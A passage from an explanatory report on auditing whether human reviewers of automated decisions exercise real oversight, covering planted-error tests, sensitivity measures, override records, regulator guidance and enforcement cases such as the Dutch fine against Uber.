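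- The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer overrides.

An auditor needs both the reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate, because a reviewer could get a perfect hit rate by rejecting everything or avoid false alarms by accepting everything.

Comparing a reviewer's hit rate with their false alarm rate shows how well they can tell wrong outputs from sound ones, separately from how readily they object in general. This ability is called sensitivity and is usually measured as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from sound ones has equal rates, so their *d′* is zero.

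Suppose an auditor plants 100 errors among a reviewer's files, and the reviewer catches 62 of them and wrongly overrides 1% of sound outputs. This gives a *d′* of about 2.6, which is far better than guessing. With only 100 planted errors, though, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 52% to 71%. The auditor can be fairly sure that the reviewer catches more than half of such errors, but not that the reviewer catches at least 60%.

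Suppose that in normal work 2% of the software's outputs are wrong, or 200 out of 10,000. The reviewer catches 124 of these and also overrides 98 of the 9,800 sound outputs. That makes 222 overrides, or about 2.2% of all outputs. The table compares this reviewer with two others.

| Reviewer | Overrides among 200 wrong outputs | Overrides among 9,800 sound outputs | Total override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
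| The reviewer in the test | 124 | 98 | 2.2% |
| Someone equally sensitive but readier to object | 159 | 340 | 5.0% |
| Someone who overrides files at random | 4 | 218 | 2.2% |

The reviewer who picks files at random and the one who passed the test both have an override rate of 2.2%, so a manager who saw only that rate could not tell them apart. A perfect reviewer would also have that rate if the software were wrong 2.2% of the time.

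The person with the 5% rate objects on weaker evidence but is no better at recognising errors. As a result, they catch 35 more errors and make 242 more wrong overrides. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It may well be if an override only sends the file to a colleague for ten more minutes of work, but it may not be if an override cancels a loan that someone needs by Friday.

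*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By its standard, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing. This test works well only over a long period. The reviewer who caught 62 errors would finish a day's quota of 36 files without an override about 45% of the time, but the chance of finishing 300 files without one is about one in 1,000.

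A low hit rate shows that the oversight is weak, but not whether the cause is the reviewer, the screen or the workload.

### The limits of planted errors

Other fields have long tested people in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapon images onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

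AI companies have begun to let outsiders test their automated monitors like this. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research know of no published test of the human reviewers who handle what those monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

A planted error has to resemble the mistakes the system really makes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI tools to find them. The best tool found 71 and the worst 30. Together the tools found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study tested AI reviewers, not people, but a test of loan officers could mislead in the same way if it contained only misread salaries and no missing documents.

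Litvak also did not measure how often the tools flagged sound passages, and does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. A bank would need to do a lot of work to measure the false alarm rate. If a reviewer wrongly overrides one of 100 sound files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%. If the reviewer wrongly overrides ten of 1,000, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but someone has to establish that all 1,000 files were sound.

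People also behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The bank can reduce this problem by spreading the errors out. At three a day among 60 files, it would take about seven weeks to plant 100. But this would still raise the share of wrong files from 2% to about 7%, which may make reviewers more suspicious. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this added suspicion as a benefit, because regular planted faults keep people in the habit of checking. A bank that wants the benefit should keep planting errors, since results from a period with tests are weaker evidence about a period without them.

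The results should also be used to judge only the team as a whole. If four reviewers share the 100 errors, each sees 25. Someone who caught 16 of them could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%, a range much too wide to justify a bonus or a dismissal.

Planted errors can also harm applicants. If the bank altered 100 real applications and reviewers caught 62 of the errors, 38 people would get a wrong decision unless the bank held back the letters and corrected them. Invented applicants avoid this, but a conscientious officer may phone the employer and discover that it doesn't exist, so the bank would have to arrange for somebody to answer. Reviewing 100 invented files also takes nearly 17 hours that reviewers could spend on real ones.

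The most important limit is that someone has to know the right answer in advance. An auditor can plant a misread salary much more easily than a case like the hospital arrears, where experienced officers may reasonably disagree about what would be fair. The test therefore measures how well people correct errors, but provides very little evidence of their ethical judgement or of whether they give applicants a proper hearing.

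### Evidence from ordinary work

Records of real decisions can reveal some problems that planted errors miss, if the organisation collects them for this purpose. The bank could ask officers to write down their own view before they see the software's recommendation, and track how often the two differ. An officer who initially disagreed with the software in 10% of cases, but in only 1% after seeing its recommendation, is giving way to it. That might be wise if the software is usually right, so the bank would need to examine a sample of the cases where the officer changed their mind. It could also have officers decide some files without the software, to check whether they can still do the job.

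A second reviewer can help estimate how many errors the first one missed. Suppose two officers independently read the same 500 files. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. The second officer found two thirds of the first officer's 12, which suggests that the second officer's 10 are about two thirds of all the errors, or about 15 in total. Together the officers found 14, so they probably missed one. The estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same errors, which is likely when both have seen the same high-confidence score.

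*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI-generated research and code, proposes recording when people discover each defect. A bank could do the same with misread salaries, counting how many a reviewer caught before the decision and how many were discovered only through an appeal. If the second number grows while loan volume stays the same, either the review or the software is probably getting worse. Neither count includes errors that nobody discovers, and applicants seldom appeal approvals.

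Overseers' opinions of their own performance are weak evidence that oversight works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new screen for checking the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Interviews are more useful when the auditor asks about events. An auditor can ask an officer when they last reversed a refusal, how their manager reacted, and what they would do if they thought the software was failing across the board. An officer who doesn't know whom to call can't stop the system, even if their job description gives them that power. Interviews in Polish job centres could have revealed that staff feared their supervisors, which a log of overrides would not show. Officers may be reluctant to say such things to an auditor their manager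 has hired, so they need to be able to answer in confidence.

### What regulators ask for

The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so most current demands for evidence come from data protection regulators. Under the ICO's draft guidance, as Leiu summarises it, a reviewer has to look at each decision before it takes effect, and organisations should keep clear records. Spot checks are therefore not enough. If a bank audits 10% of its automatic refusals, the other 90% still count as solely automated.

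According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch authority's draft guidance from March 2025 similarly requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm, and to use that authority when the case warrants it. To check whether assessors use their authority, a regulator would need evidence of what they actually did.

The ICO's study of automated recruitment shows how one might tell whether oversight is real. Employers generally said that their hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its example, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications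 and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

One application process can therefore include real oversight for the people it accepts and none for those it rejects. The average review time might still look acceptable if the manager spent ten minutes on each green candidate and five seconds on each red one.

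The ICO also concludes that helping to design the scoring does not make managers and psychologists sufficiently involved, because they do that work long before anyone makes a decision about a real candidate. Anticipatory oversight goes further than design, but an individual rejection would probably still fall under the UK's rules on automated decisions, even if such oversight helped a provider or deployer satisfy Article 14.

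### Has anyone been punished for nominal oversight?

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine in this area, for making decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 with no human involved. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers lost their income from the platform while suspended. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the process.

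CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

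In a smaller case, closer to that of the bank, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*. The company's software had refused credit to applicants with good credit scores, without any human input, and the company did not adequately answer those who asked why. Here too, the regulator penalised missing oversight and poor explanations, not a reviewer who approved the result without checking it.

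The ICO found nominal oversight and responded by writing to 16 organisations that it believed were using automated decisions in recruitment. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the organisations have committed to improving their practices.

The difference in treatment may partly reflect what regulators can prove. If no employee had access to a decision before it took effect, a regulator can prove that from the system's records. If an employee opened the file and clicked, the regulator has to show that the click involved no real judgment, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a given decision. Patterns are easier to establish. The Court of Justice in *SCHUFA* had evidence that lenders refused almost everyone with a low score, and the ICO looked at how managers treated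 low-scoring candidates as a group. To fine a company for rubber-stamping, a regulator could combine such a pattern with review times, planted errors and interviews, without proving what any one officer was thinking.
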